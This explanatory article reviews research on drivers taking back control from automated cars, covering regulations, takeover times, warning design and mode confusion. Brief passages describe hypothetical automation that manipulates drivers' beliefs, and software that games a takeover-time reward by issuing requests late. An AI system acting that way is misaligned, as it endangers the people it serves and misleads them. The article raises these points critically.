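# Automation that strategically shapes when humans take back control

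## What does it mean for automation to shape when a driver takes over?

In automated driving, a takeover happens when a person resumes driving from the automation, either at the car's request or by their own choice. Takeovers are usually described as responses to an alarm: the car meets something it cannot handle and alerts the driver, who has a limited time to react. Drivers also judge the car for themselves, based partly on its behaviour. How early it brakes, where it sits in the lane and what its display shows all affect what a driver thinks it can do and what it will do next. Software could in principle predict those effects and choose its actions accordingly, which is called strategic automation. Its models come largely from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides.

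### A drive towards roadworks

Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 108 km/h (30 metres a second). It has conditional automation, which means it drives itself within set conditions and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. The driver is watching a film on the centre screen. Four hundred metres ahead, the lane markings stop and cones divert traffic to one side.

The car's cameras have detected the cones, and its software cannot steer through this stretch, which has no markings. The driver doesn't know this and, after an uneventful hour, believes the car is coping, as it will for a few more seconds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems of this type on motorways, lists road construction and missing markings among the events that call for a "transition demand", its term for a takeover request. The car must issue the request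 as soon as it detects the problem. It must also suspend the film and, within four seconds, make the request more insistent.

The time budget and the takeover time are both measured from the moment the car asks the driver to take over. The time budget runs until the automation stops driving or the car reaches the hazard. The takeover time runs until the driver's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual thresholds for that input as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past a tenth of its travel, so putting a hand on the wheel does not count. Takeover times vary widely, and the time budget has to exceed the time the particular driver needs on that occasion.

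If nobody responds, the car stops itself in what the United Nations regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Barring a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At constant speed the car covers 300 metres in those ten seconds, and it needs about 112 more to stop. With 400 metres' notice, it would stop some 12 metres past the first cone unless it slowed down while it waited, as the regulation allows. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. No rule can guarantee that for cones the sensors have only just detected, though the car must still brake in an emergency to avoid hitting anything.

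The manoeuvre leads to a minimal risk condition, a stop in the least dangerous place that the car can reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, China's new national standard for automated driving links the two in the same way: if the fallback user, the person who must be ready to resume driving, fails to do so, the car performs the manoeuvre to reach the condition. The stop can still be dangerous. A car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane, hazard lights on, with motorway traffic coming up behind.

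### The same roadworks with partial automation

A car with partial automation also steers and controls its speed, and the two cars might look identical from the passenger seat, but the driver's duty is different. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the human must supervise at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the human may stop watching but remains the fallback user. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within its set conditions.

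UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum, governs partial automation and states that responsibility never passes from the driver to the car. A practical reason is that such a car may not detect that it has reached its limits. The regulation's original text requires the manufacturer to document any limit the car cannot detect and justify why operation remains safe, which it can do partly on the grounds that the driver is watching. At the cones, then, the car may warn the driver, or it may keep steering by something it has misclassified as a lane marking. If it keeps steering, it issues no request, and the takeover depends entirely on what the driver sees and believes.

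The driver can take control at any time by override, an input that works without the automation's agreement. In a partially automated car, the steering force needed to override must not exceed 50 newtons. For conditional automation, the United Nations regulation requires a steering threshold that varies with the driver's attentiveness, so that a drowsy driver who leans on the wheel by accident does not take control. Braking harder than the car is braking always overrides its speed control.

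Some designs have no single moment of handover. Under shared control, human and automation act on the same controls at the same time. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the simplest version as a weighted sum:

u_s = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c

Here u_h is the driver's input, u_c is the automation's input, and u_s is the input that reaches the vehicle. The weight λ runs from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the driver does. A takeover in such a car is a rise in λ, which can be gradual.

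Conditionally and partially automated cars both use driver monitoring, meaning sensors and software that estimate whether the driver is attentive. In a conditionally automated car, it checks that the fallback user is in the seat, belted and awake enough to respond. In a partially automated car, it checks the driver's hands and eyes. UNECE requires a visual warning after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, though the car may delay it by up to five more if the driver's eyes are on the road. Looking away from the road for five seconds also triggers a warning. If the driver ignores the whole sequence of warnings, the car stops itself, as at Level 3. According to the regulation, these systems cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. A driver can look straight at traffic cones while thinking about something else. The driver's beliefs about the car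 are even harder to assess, and software can only infer them.

### Why reliable automation gets poor supervision

Partial automation asks a person to watch for rare failures, and people are bad at that. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on this problem, Bainbridge (1983) discusses process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She cites laboratory studies of vigilance and argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to monitor for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm has failed.

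Besides boredom, Bainbridge describes other problems with taking over. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. And operators tend to be called on to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe an "irony" in this sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

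The same pattern appears on the road, although a motorway gives a driver more to look at than a chemical plant's panel of steady dials. *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, describes a study that filmed twelve people driving a Tesla with an early version of Autopilot on British public roads for about 40 minutes each. Eleven of them drove with no hands on the wheel for at least a minute at some point. One missed the visual warning for 15 seconds, looked confused when the tone sounded, and took hold of the wheel only after the safety driver stepped in, 77 seconds after letting go. The sample is small, the software is long out of date, and the researchers were prompting drivers to switch control back and forth. But the study does show that an alert and willing driver can miss a warning entirely.

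Bainbridge's paper predates the idea of strategic automation, but two of its remarks bear directly on it. First, good automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. A car that steers smoothly along fading lane markings likewise hides the problem from the driver, though nobody planned this. Bainbridge's remedy was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Second, Bainbridge discussed the suggestion of keeping operators alert by giving them more signals to respond to, and wrote that it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting the system. This is already an argument about how choosing a machine's behaviour for its effect on a person's beliefs can backfire.

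### Beliefs about capability and beliefs about intent

A driver who is not checking the car continuously has to rely on beliefs about what it can handle (its capability) and what it will do next (its intent). Intent here means the car's planned manoeuvre and does not imply that the car has wishes. UNECE covers the two in separate, neighbouring paragraphs. One requires messages that encourage the driver to understand the system's state and capabilities, and the other requires messages that encourage the driver to understand its intended control outputs.

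Drivers take over sooner when they doubt the car's capability and later when they are confident in it, sometimes waiting until the car requests a takeover or even longer. Banks and colleagues filmed one driver whose car, while on Autopilot, sounded a collision alarm for a car waiting in a right-turn lane, which a human driver would have passed without concern. The driver took over at once and did not switch Autopilot back on for the rest of the trip. This is consistent with a loss of confidence, though the video cannot show what the driver was thinking.

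Intent works differently. Suppose the driver at the cones is sure that the car can merge into the next lane. If the driver also expects it to merge behind the lorry alongside, there is no reason to intervene. If it seems about to merge in front of the lorry, the driver will grab the wheel, with confidence in its sensors and steering quite intact. (A false belief about which mode is active, known as mode confusion, is a separate problem again.)

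A single action can shift both beliefs in opposite directions. When the car eases off the accelerator before the cones, one driver concludes that it has lost the lane and takes over, while another concludes that it has detected the lorry and is making room, and lets it keep driving. Anyone designing a car to influence takeovers through its driving has to deal with this ambiguity.

### Fixed, adaptive and strategic systems at the same cones

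In the example of the conditionally automated car and the film, a fixed-rule system requests a takeover when it detects the cones, with the same tone and at the same speed whoever is in the seat. The driver gets 400 metres at 30 metres a second, or about 13 seconds, which is plenty for most people. But Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are skewed, that some drivers need much longer than the average, and that a time budget based on the average is too short for them.

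An adaptive system responds to the driver's measured state. The framework that Liang and colleagues propose sets the time budget as a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Here the monitoring camera shows the driver's eyes on the film and hands in the lap, so the software predicts a slow response. The distance to the cones is fixed, but the system can give the driver more time by slowing the car. Slowing from 108 to 72 km/h over the first five seconds increases the budget from about 13 seconds to nearly 19. If the driver were already watching the road, the system would hold the car's speed.

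A strategic system also predicts what the driver will conclude. At 400 metres the road may still look clear, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake early takeover requests for false alarms. The software predicts that this driver will think nothing is wrong if it sounds a tone at steady speed, but will suspect a problem if it touches the brakes firmly just before the tone. It therefore brakes to create that suspicion, even if 13 seconds would have been enough time to take over.

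The adaptive car and the strategic car have both slowed down, so they look the same from outside. The difference appears when the road and the driver's posture stay the same and only the driver's beliefs change, for example because this driver has had three false alarms this week. The fixed and adaptive systems would then act as before, while the strategic system might brake harder or choose another signal.

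Whether a car is strategic depends on what its software computes on the road. A designer who picks a tone because it alarms people is thinking about drivers' beliefs, but the car that plays it is following a fixed rule. The same is true of the messages that UNECE requires. The regulations also already include adaptive elements, such as a hands-on warning that can wait while the driver's eyes are on the road. The strategic car in this example is hypothetical. Production cars warn and monitor their drivers, but showing that any of them plans its signals around a driver's beliefs would take separate evidence.

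### Players, payoffs, beliefs and equilibrium

Wang and colleagues divide the methods for setting the weight λ in shared control into rule-based and game-theoretic ones, so game theory is already a familiar tool in this field. But such a game can model steering without modeling anyone's beliefs, and strategic automation needs both.

A player is anyone or anything whose choices affect the outcome, here the driver and the automation. A payoff is a number that shows how an outcome ranks for a player. The driver's payoffs represent what the driver cares about, while the automation's designers choose its payoffs, such as penalties for collisions and needless interruptions. A belief is the probability a player assigns to something it cannot observe.

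Suppose a crash is a loss of 100 to the driver, the interruption of taking over is a loss of 5, and a takeover always prevents the crash. Let p be the driver's belief that the car can get through the cones alone. The expected loss from leaving it to the car is then 100 × (1 − p), so the driver should take over whenever p is below 0.95. After an hour of faultless driving, p is 0.98 and the driver leaves the car in control. If the car then brakes lightly and p falls to 0.90, the driver takes over.

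Suppose the car's true chance of getting through was 0.60. The driver is then right to take over but still greatly overestimates the car's chances. Calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches what the automation can do in that situation, would require p to fall to 0.60. Software that optimises only the moment of takeover gains nothing by lowering p beyond 0.95. With different payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for interruptions, the same software might keep p high by driving smoothly and showing a calm display.

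Drivers, however, learn what a brake tap means only from experience. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In one equilibrium, the car taps its brakes only near its limits, and the driver takes over on feeling a tap. Tapping on an easy stretch would interrupt the driver needlessly, and failing to tap at the cones would risk a crash, so the automation would do worse by changing when it taps. The driver would do worse by ignoring the taps. In another equilibrium, the taps come at random, so the driver learns nothing from them and ignores them, and the automation then gains nothing by tapping more carefully. This equilibrium is just as stable as long as hazards are rare enough to keep the driver's general confidence above 0.95, and it leaves the driver watching the film when the car reaches the cones.

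## How well do drivers take over when the car asks?

In the payoff example, a takeover always prevented the crash. In practice, drivers can take over too late, or in time but badly. Researchers have studied both problems mostly in driving simulators. They usually find that drivers make their first input about two to four seconds after the request, though this time depends heavily on how early the car asks. Drivers need much longer to get back to driving normally.

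### From the request to steady driving

Suppose the request sounds while the driver is watching a film. The driver must notice the tone, recognise it as a request and stop watching. They look at the road and move their hands and feet to the controls, while working out what lies ahead, whether anything is alongside, and whether to brake or steer. The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. Steady steering and a normal pattern of glances return later. The steps overlap, and a delay in any of them can hold up the rest.

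In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues timed the later steps of a takeover in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Their 20 participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself, and took over for events such as roadworks, missing lane lines and a slow vehicle ahead. On average they pressed the manual-driving button or the brake pedal 4.1 seconds after the car's request, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second. They often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road, and their steering varied more than usual for up to 30 seconds. The researchers concluded that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking control.

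The gaze figure should be discounted somewhat. It is based on the share of time drivers spent looking at the road over a running 17-second window, with 70 per cent as the threshold for normal. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, even a driver who kept watching the road without a break would need around ten seconds to reach the threshold. The experiment also included no hazard during those seconds, so it could not show whether drivers would have missed one. Still, the steering result is consistent with the gaze result, and Schwarz and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

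### How long the first input takes

Most studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 such studies with 4,556 participants, is the usual baseline. It covers 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry. Because the 520 figures are group averages, they don't show how much drivers within each group differed, though later papers sometimes describe them as single takeovers.

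Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than short | +1.35 s |
| Other task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Traffic rather than none | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
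| Any request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Some of the large effects have simple causes. A driver holding a phone must put it down and return a hand to the wheel, and a driver absorbed in a film can miss a silent message. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with caution.

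Conditions that slowed the average driver also widened the spread of response times, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The published averages leave out people who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

Liang and colleagues' review describes the spread in individual experiments rather than pooling the effects again. In one experiment, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, and older drivers took 4.33, with standard deviations of about 1.8 seconds in both groups. An older driver one standard deviation slower than average would therefore need more than six seconds. In another experiment, age made little difference, but young drivers with no other task slowed from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 in heavy traffic. After such experiments, researchers recommended time budgets ranging from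 5 to 15 seconds.

### A median and a slow takeover at 120 km/h

In one experiment in the review, Melcher and colleagues gave drivers a time budget of ten seconds. The median takeover time was 3.5 seconds and the slowest was 6.7. Suppose two drivers with these takeover times are travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) towards a blocked lane, and each car holds its speed until its driver's first input.

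| | Median driver (3.5 s) | Slowest driver (6.7 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the first input | 117 m | 223 m |
| Distance left with a 10 s budget (333 m) | 217 m | 110 m |
| Braking needed to stop in that distance | 2.6 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| Distance left with a 7 s budget (233 m) | 117 m | 10 m |
| Braking needed to stop in that distance | 4.8 m/s² | beyond any car's brakes |

Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, which is enough for both the median and the slow driver to stop, though the slow driver has to brake hard. Researchers most often use seven seconds in experiments. That is enough for the median driver, but the slow driver reaches the obstacle almost as soon as they touch the controls. A shorter budget would probably make that driver respond a little faster, but even a full second saved would leave only 43 metres, too little for an ordinary car to stop.

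### Fast reactions and good driving

A driver can take over quickly and still do the wrong thing. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which takeover requests came either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. A driver who responds quickly by braking hard may be hit from behind if a lorry is following closely.

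Research on ordinary braking distinguishes how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to, and Zhang and colleagues apply the same distinction to takeovers. When drivers have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their posture before taking over. A short average takeover time can therefore be a sign that the situation was dangerous.

The speed and quality of a driver's reaction also seem to depend on different things. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers do nine takeovers each in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, and analysed 466 of the takeovers. The car drove at 100 km/h and requested a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a crash scene in its lane. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand.

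They then trained a machine-learning model to predict performance from each driver's characteristics, such as age and experience, and checked how much its error fell when they added either situational awareness or spare capacity as an input. Situational awareness is what the driver perceives and understands of the scene and expects to happen next. Spare capacity is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task.

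Adding awareness cut the prediction error by 9 to 10 per cent for the reflex-like responses, pressing the manual-driving button and looking back at the road, but adding spare capacity made no significant difference. For takeover time, spare capacity cut the error by 11.8 per cent and awareness by 5.6 per cent. Spare capacity also improved predictions of the hardest braking (by 13.1 per cent) and the sharpest steering (by 10.0 per cent), while awareness did not help significantly with either. So an alert driver may look up at once and still swerve, because heavy traffic leaves little capacity to plan a better response. Neither awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved predictions of how close in time the car came to a collision, which is arguably the most important measure.

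A car could not use this model as it is, because the model relies on drivers' ratings of their own capability and the difficulty of the task. Drivers gave these ratings after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. Even with every input included, the predicted takeover time was off by 0.88 seconds on average. A car at 120 km/h travels 29 metres in that time, so a time budget based on such a prediction needs a generous margin.

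### Asking earlier or later

Drivers respond later when they get more warning. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulator study with warnings 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds ahead, builds on earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. At the middle value of 0.25 seconds, a driver warned ten seconds ahead instead of seven makes the first input 0.75 seconds later but still has 2.25 seconds more to manoeuvre, and so a better chance of doing it well.

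Liang and colleagues hypothesize in their review that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then slowly get worse. They call for experiments to measure this inverted U. There are hints of the decline in one experiment, where drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds and gave more attention to their other task with nine. Drivers may also stop believing requests that repeatedly seem premature.

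Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, looked for the time margin that makes a takeover safest and most comfortable. They used the same simulator, nine scenarios and number of drivers as the Delft study of awareness and capacity, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other. With the time budget fixed at seven seconds, denser traffic made drivers feel more rushed and more at risk, and they braked harder and steered more sharply. A harder memory task also raised perceived risk, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Safety and comfort were best when about five to six seconds remained after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget with a buffer based on drivers' preferences.

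Every driver had seven seconds to take over, so those with five or six seconds left were the ones who had reacted within one or two. The experiment shows that drivers who reacted quickly did well under a fixed time budget, but not that slower drivers would do equally well if the car gave them ten seconds. Drivers also said how much time they would have liked, and their preferred buffer was fairly stable across traffic levels, but that is evidence about comfort more than safety.

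The timing of the request has a large effect on the takeover. Drivers who are asked later respond faster, but they brake more, glance at their mirrors less and probably take over less well than drivers who are asked earlier. Software can exploit this effect without a model of the driver's beliefs. If it is trained with a reward for short takeover times, it can earn the reward by asking late. Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion about human designers, writing that a low average takeover time "should not necessarily be a design target". They would prefer longer-range sensors.

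### Warnings in stages

A staged warning, with an early message to get ready and a later command to act, can greatly delay drivers' responses. Schwarz and colleagues report a test-track study, funded by the US road safety agency NHTSA, in which drivers responded to a single urgent alert in 2.1 to 2.3 seconds on average. When the warning began with "Prepare for manual control" and grew more insistent over four stages, they took 17 seconds. The opening message came with a countdown, which may explain part of the delay.

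Drivers in the Iowa simulator showed a similar pattern. Before a motorway exit, they saw an alert with three ten-second stages: informational, cautionary, and red for imminent. One group took over after 7.6 seconds on average. The largest group waited 22.4 seconds, until just after the red alert appeared, and one person took 31.6. Many drivers evidently took the early stages as permission to continue the quiz. That may be sensible if they also glanced at the road now and then, but we can't tell from response times alone whether they did.

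Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, tested peppermint scent as an extra cue. Their 18 participants spent 20 minutes in monotonous automated driving in a simulator before a tone signaled them to take over, with a stationary vehicle ahead. An experimenter released the scent by hand when prompted by the software, either with the tone or three seconds before it.

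| | Tone alone | Scent signal with tone | Scent signal 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable trials | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Mean takeover time (trials measured) | 3.78 s (9) | 3.18 s (11) | 2.12 s (6) |
| Trials ending in a collision | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Trials in which the driver reported the scent | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The results appear to favor the early scent, but the evidence is weak. Technical faults eliminated 21 of the 54 planned trials, and only two participants completed all three versions. Each version also used a different driving scenario, which might explain any difference between them. In six of the eight early-scent trials, there is no report that the driver smelled anything. In a pilot test, people noticed the smell about three seconds after the spray, so the "early" scent may have arrived around the time of the tone, and the "simultaneous" scent after many drivers had already reacted.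 Wang and colleagues treat the differences as hypotheses to test in a better experiment.

Nearly half of the trials, 16 of 33, ended in a collision, although the participants had no film or quiz to distract them and their task was to monitor the road. Drivers rated the tone with simultaneous scent as the most effective version, but it had the hardest braking and the highest share of collisions. The numbers are too small for the ranking to mean much, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of choosing a takeover request based on drivers' ratings.

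Some designs give drivers information before a takeover request is needed. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores using vibrations to keep drivers aware of road conditions while they do something else. Takeover requests tend to combine several senses, so drivers should be less likely to mistake a touch-only cue for a command to drive. *Driver Assistant* (2025) describes a language model designed to persuade drivers, before any handover begins, to adjust their other activities as the road becomes riskier. The experiment, in a mock-up cockpit, compares it with plain spoken alerts such as "Construction zone approaching".

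### When no request comes

A failure is silent when the car does not detect its own limit, as can happen with partial automation at the cones. Researchers have studied silent failures much less. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request. Schwarz and colleagues called silent failures "particularly concerning" but left them out of their experiment.

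Within the same experiments, drivers took over about 0.58 seconds faster with a request than without one. This difference probably understates the benefit of a request. Without a request, takeover time is measured from the start of the critical event, and drivers who never notice the event have no takeover time to record, so the average leaves out the worst outcomes.

A comparison across experiments even makes requests look harmful, because drivers took an average of 2.75 seconds to take over with a request and 2.40 without one. This is probably because experiments without requests more often simulated partial automation, in which participants had to watch the road and had less to put down. Zhang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so drivers could act before the car asked. An attentive driver can compensate for a missing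 request if they can see the problem, such as a row of cones. But if the car has misread a lane marking, the driver may have no such clue until it starts to drift. Handing over steering gradually instead of all at once doesn't help either if the software hasn't detected that the driver needs to take over.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. Simulator quality made no significant difference to takeover times, which is mildly reassuring, but even the best simulators share some problems.

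Participants in simulator studies know a request is coming. In the Delft experiments, drivers had a practice session and then nine requests, each within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting. An owner on a familiar motorway might go for weeks without one. In the meta-analysis, drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies, 92 of 129, tested the same people in more than one condition. Simulator results therefore probably overstate how well drivers handle a first, unexpected request.

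Another bias works in the opposite direction. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. Because the two biases have opposite effects, no simple correction converts simulator times into road times. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect may carry over to real driving even where the exact times do not. The finding that a handheld phone slows takeovers is therefore safer to use than the figure of 1.33 seconds.

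The largest set of road data that Liang and colleagues discuss covers 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis, and averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These results do not show that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on real roads, because manufacturers usually test their cars with trained drivers who are already watching the road. If they did so here, the drivers were in a very different position from someone who has been watching a film for an hour. The test-track average for an urgent alert, just over two seconds, is closer to the simulator results, but those drivers also knew they were in an experiment.

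Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and many of the experiments they pooled had only about 20 participants.

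## Why do drivers mistake what the car is doing and what they must do?

Participants in takeover experiments usually know that the car is driving and that a request will come. Drivers on the road can be wrong about both. Someone who wrongly believes that the car is steering will not take over, however much time is available, until the car drifts or something else reveals the mistake. Researchers have observed drivers making such errors on public roads, but only in small groups. Larger surveys suggest that many owners misunderstand how their cars respond when they steer.

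### Three errors at the roadworks

A driver may not know which mode is active. Suppose the car approaching the cones offers both Level 2 and Level 3, and the driver believes the car is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2. The driver will wait for a takeover request, but none will come if the software has misread the cones. If all the automation is actually off, the car will not send a request, and it will leave its lane at the next bend.

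A driver may also know which mode is on but misunderstand what it requires of them. For example, a driver may see from the display that Level 2 is on but think that Level 2 allows them to watch a film. A clearer mode indicator would not help, because the driver has read it correctly.

Finally, a driver may switch mode by accident, for example by resting a foot on the brake pedal. Drivers who notice the change lose time working out what happened, while those who don't notice believe the car is still steering when nobody is.

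Some mode errors are harmless. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel in Level 3 may have misunderstood the mode, or may not trust it, but is well placed to take over. Counting all mode errors alike can therefore overstate the danger.

Some drivers don't know which driver assistance features their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that a published catalogue listed as having adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping assistance helps with steering. Of these owners, 17.1 per cent said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4 per cent said it had no lane keeping assistance. The researchers could not inspect the cars, so a few of those owners may have been right.

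Drivers' own reports are a poor guide to mode confusion. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues gave a questionnaire to owners of Level 2 cars, who agreed strongly that they always know when the automation is on, with a mean of 4.42 out of 5. But drivers who have mistaken the mode don't know it and can't report it, so researchers have to watch people drive to detect the mistake.

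### Sixteen drivers and a hidden chauffeur

For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 participants drive a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 through Volvo's own assistance system, and what appeared to be Level 3. In Level 3, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car with concealed controls while a colleague beside them operated the display. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz car.

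Each drive lasted about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, with around eight minutes of Level 3 in each direction. The researchers explained both systems beforehand. Drivers could start Level 3 only when the car offered it, by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel. To take over, they had to hold down the same buttons, which returned the car to manual driving. Halfway through, the researchers swapped one display design for another.

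| Error | Display A | Display B | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Trying to start Level 3 when unavailable | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 |
| Switching off Level 2 by accident | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 at the wrong time is four in the paper's text but 15 in its results table. Four is more plausible because, in a second analysis of the same drives, five people made all the errors of this general kind.

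Taking both hands off in Level 2 is the most worrying of these errors, because the system needed the driver to be ready to steer. In two of the 11 cases the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test the car, and in the other nine the driver let go completely. The video doesn't show whether those drivers thought they were in Level 3 or knew they were in Level 2 and thought it worked hands-free. Kim and colleagues also suggest that a few minutes of Level 3 may have got people used to letting go.

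The drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or the accelerator. After a while they noticed from the display that it was off, but they did not understand why, and some did it again. Drivers were confused by a takeover request only the first time they received one. Two of the three confused drivers had expected the car to drop back to Level 2, which they had been using before. A driver who expects this might respond to the request in good time and then relax their grip, thinking the car is still helping to steer.

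Kim and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study in which 21 people drove a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many of them switched the automation off by accident while using the controls, and some still believed it was active when they were responsible for steering or speed. They often discovered the change from the car's speed, for instance when it failed to slow down as they expected, which left them less time to brake. Some missed the change even though a sound accompanied it. After the drive, the participants trusted the technology more than before.

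### The same drives under two displays

If a poor display causes mode confusion, a better one should reduce it. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) tested this in *Mind Over Matter* by returning to the Gothenburg recordings. Display A showed only the most relevant information for each mode, and an earlier study had found that it could mislead drivers. The researchers had designed display B to show more explicitly what the car could do and what the driver had to do.

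This time they counted 64 errors, 31 with display A and 33 with display B. Clear cases of mode confusion were more common with display B, at 15 compared with 10 for display A. Unnecessary or inappropriate actions, such as trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place, were about equally common, at 19 with display A and 18 with display B. In the remaining two errors, both with display A, drivers failed to take over. They were alert and had their hands in the right place, but they thought the car was warning them about their grip, so they adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons, which left Level 3 on.

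Novakazi and colleagues then looked for the belief behind each error, using the video, what drivers said aloud and interviews after the drive. They traced 28 errors to confusion about what the system was for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations from sources such as magazines, and 11 to misplaced trust in what the system could handle. All 16 drivers owned cars with adaptive cruise control, and some seemed to expect Level 3 to be available just as freely. One wanted to use it in the city after reading that such systems work well there. They conclude that interface design alone cannot solve the problem.

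That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison of displays is weaker evidence for it than one might expect from the totals. Five people made all 37 inappropriate actions, so one driver could shift the result. Researchers also assigned each error a single cause, using categories from Novakazi's earlier work.

In the first analysis, attempts to start Level 3 at the wrong time fell from 16 to 3 with display B, while hands-off driving in Level 2 rose from 4 to 7. Kim and colleagues doubt that the display caused the fall, since they found nothing in display B that better explained the rule for starting Level 3. They think it may have contributed to the rise, because display A showed a large central picture of a hand on a wheel and display B used a small icon. A display can evidently prevent one error while making another more likely, and an unchanged total would hide both effects.

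### What happens after the driver brakes or steers?

A car's mode-transition logic is the set of rules that determine which functions switch off after each thing the driver does. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain, about what they thought these rules were. The survey described a car in partial or conditional automation and asked who would mainly control steering, speed and distance after the driver braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator. The table gives the share who said the driver would.

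| Driver's action | Steering, partial | Speed, partial | Steering, conditional | Speed, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 77% | 87% | 52% | 83% |
| Turns the wheel | 94% | 46% | 85% | 43% |
| Presses the accelerator | 44% | 86% | 41% | 82% |

Most people agreed that drivers take over a task when they use its control, such as steering when they turn the wheel. They split almost evenly on whether turning the wheel also ends automated speed control, and on whether pressing the accelerator ends automated steering. Fewer than 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know", so people evidently held differing opinions.

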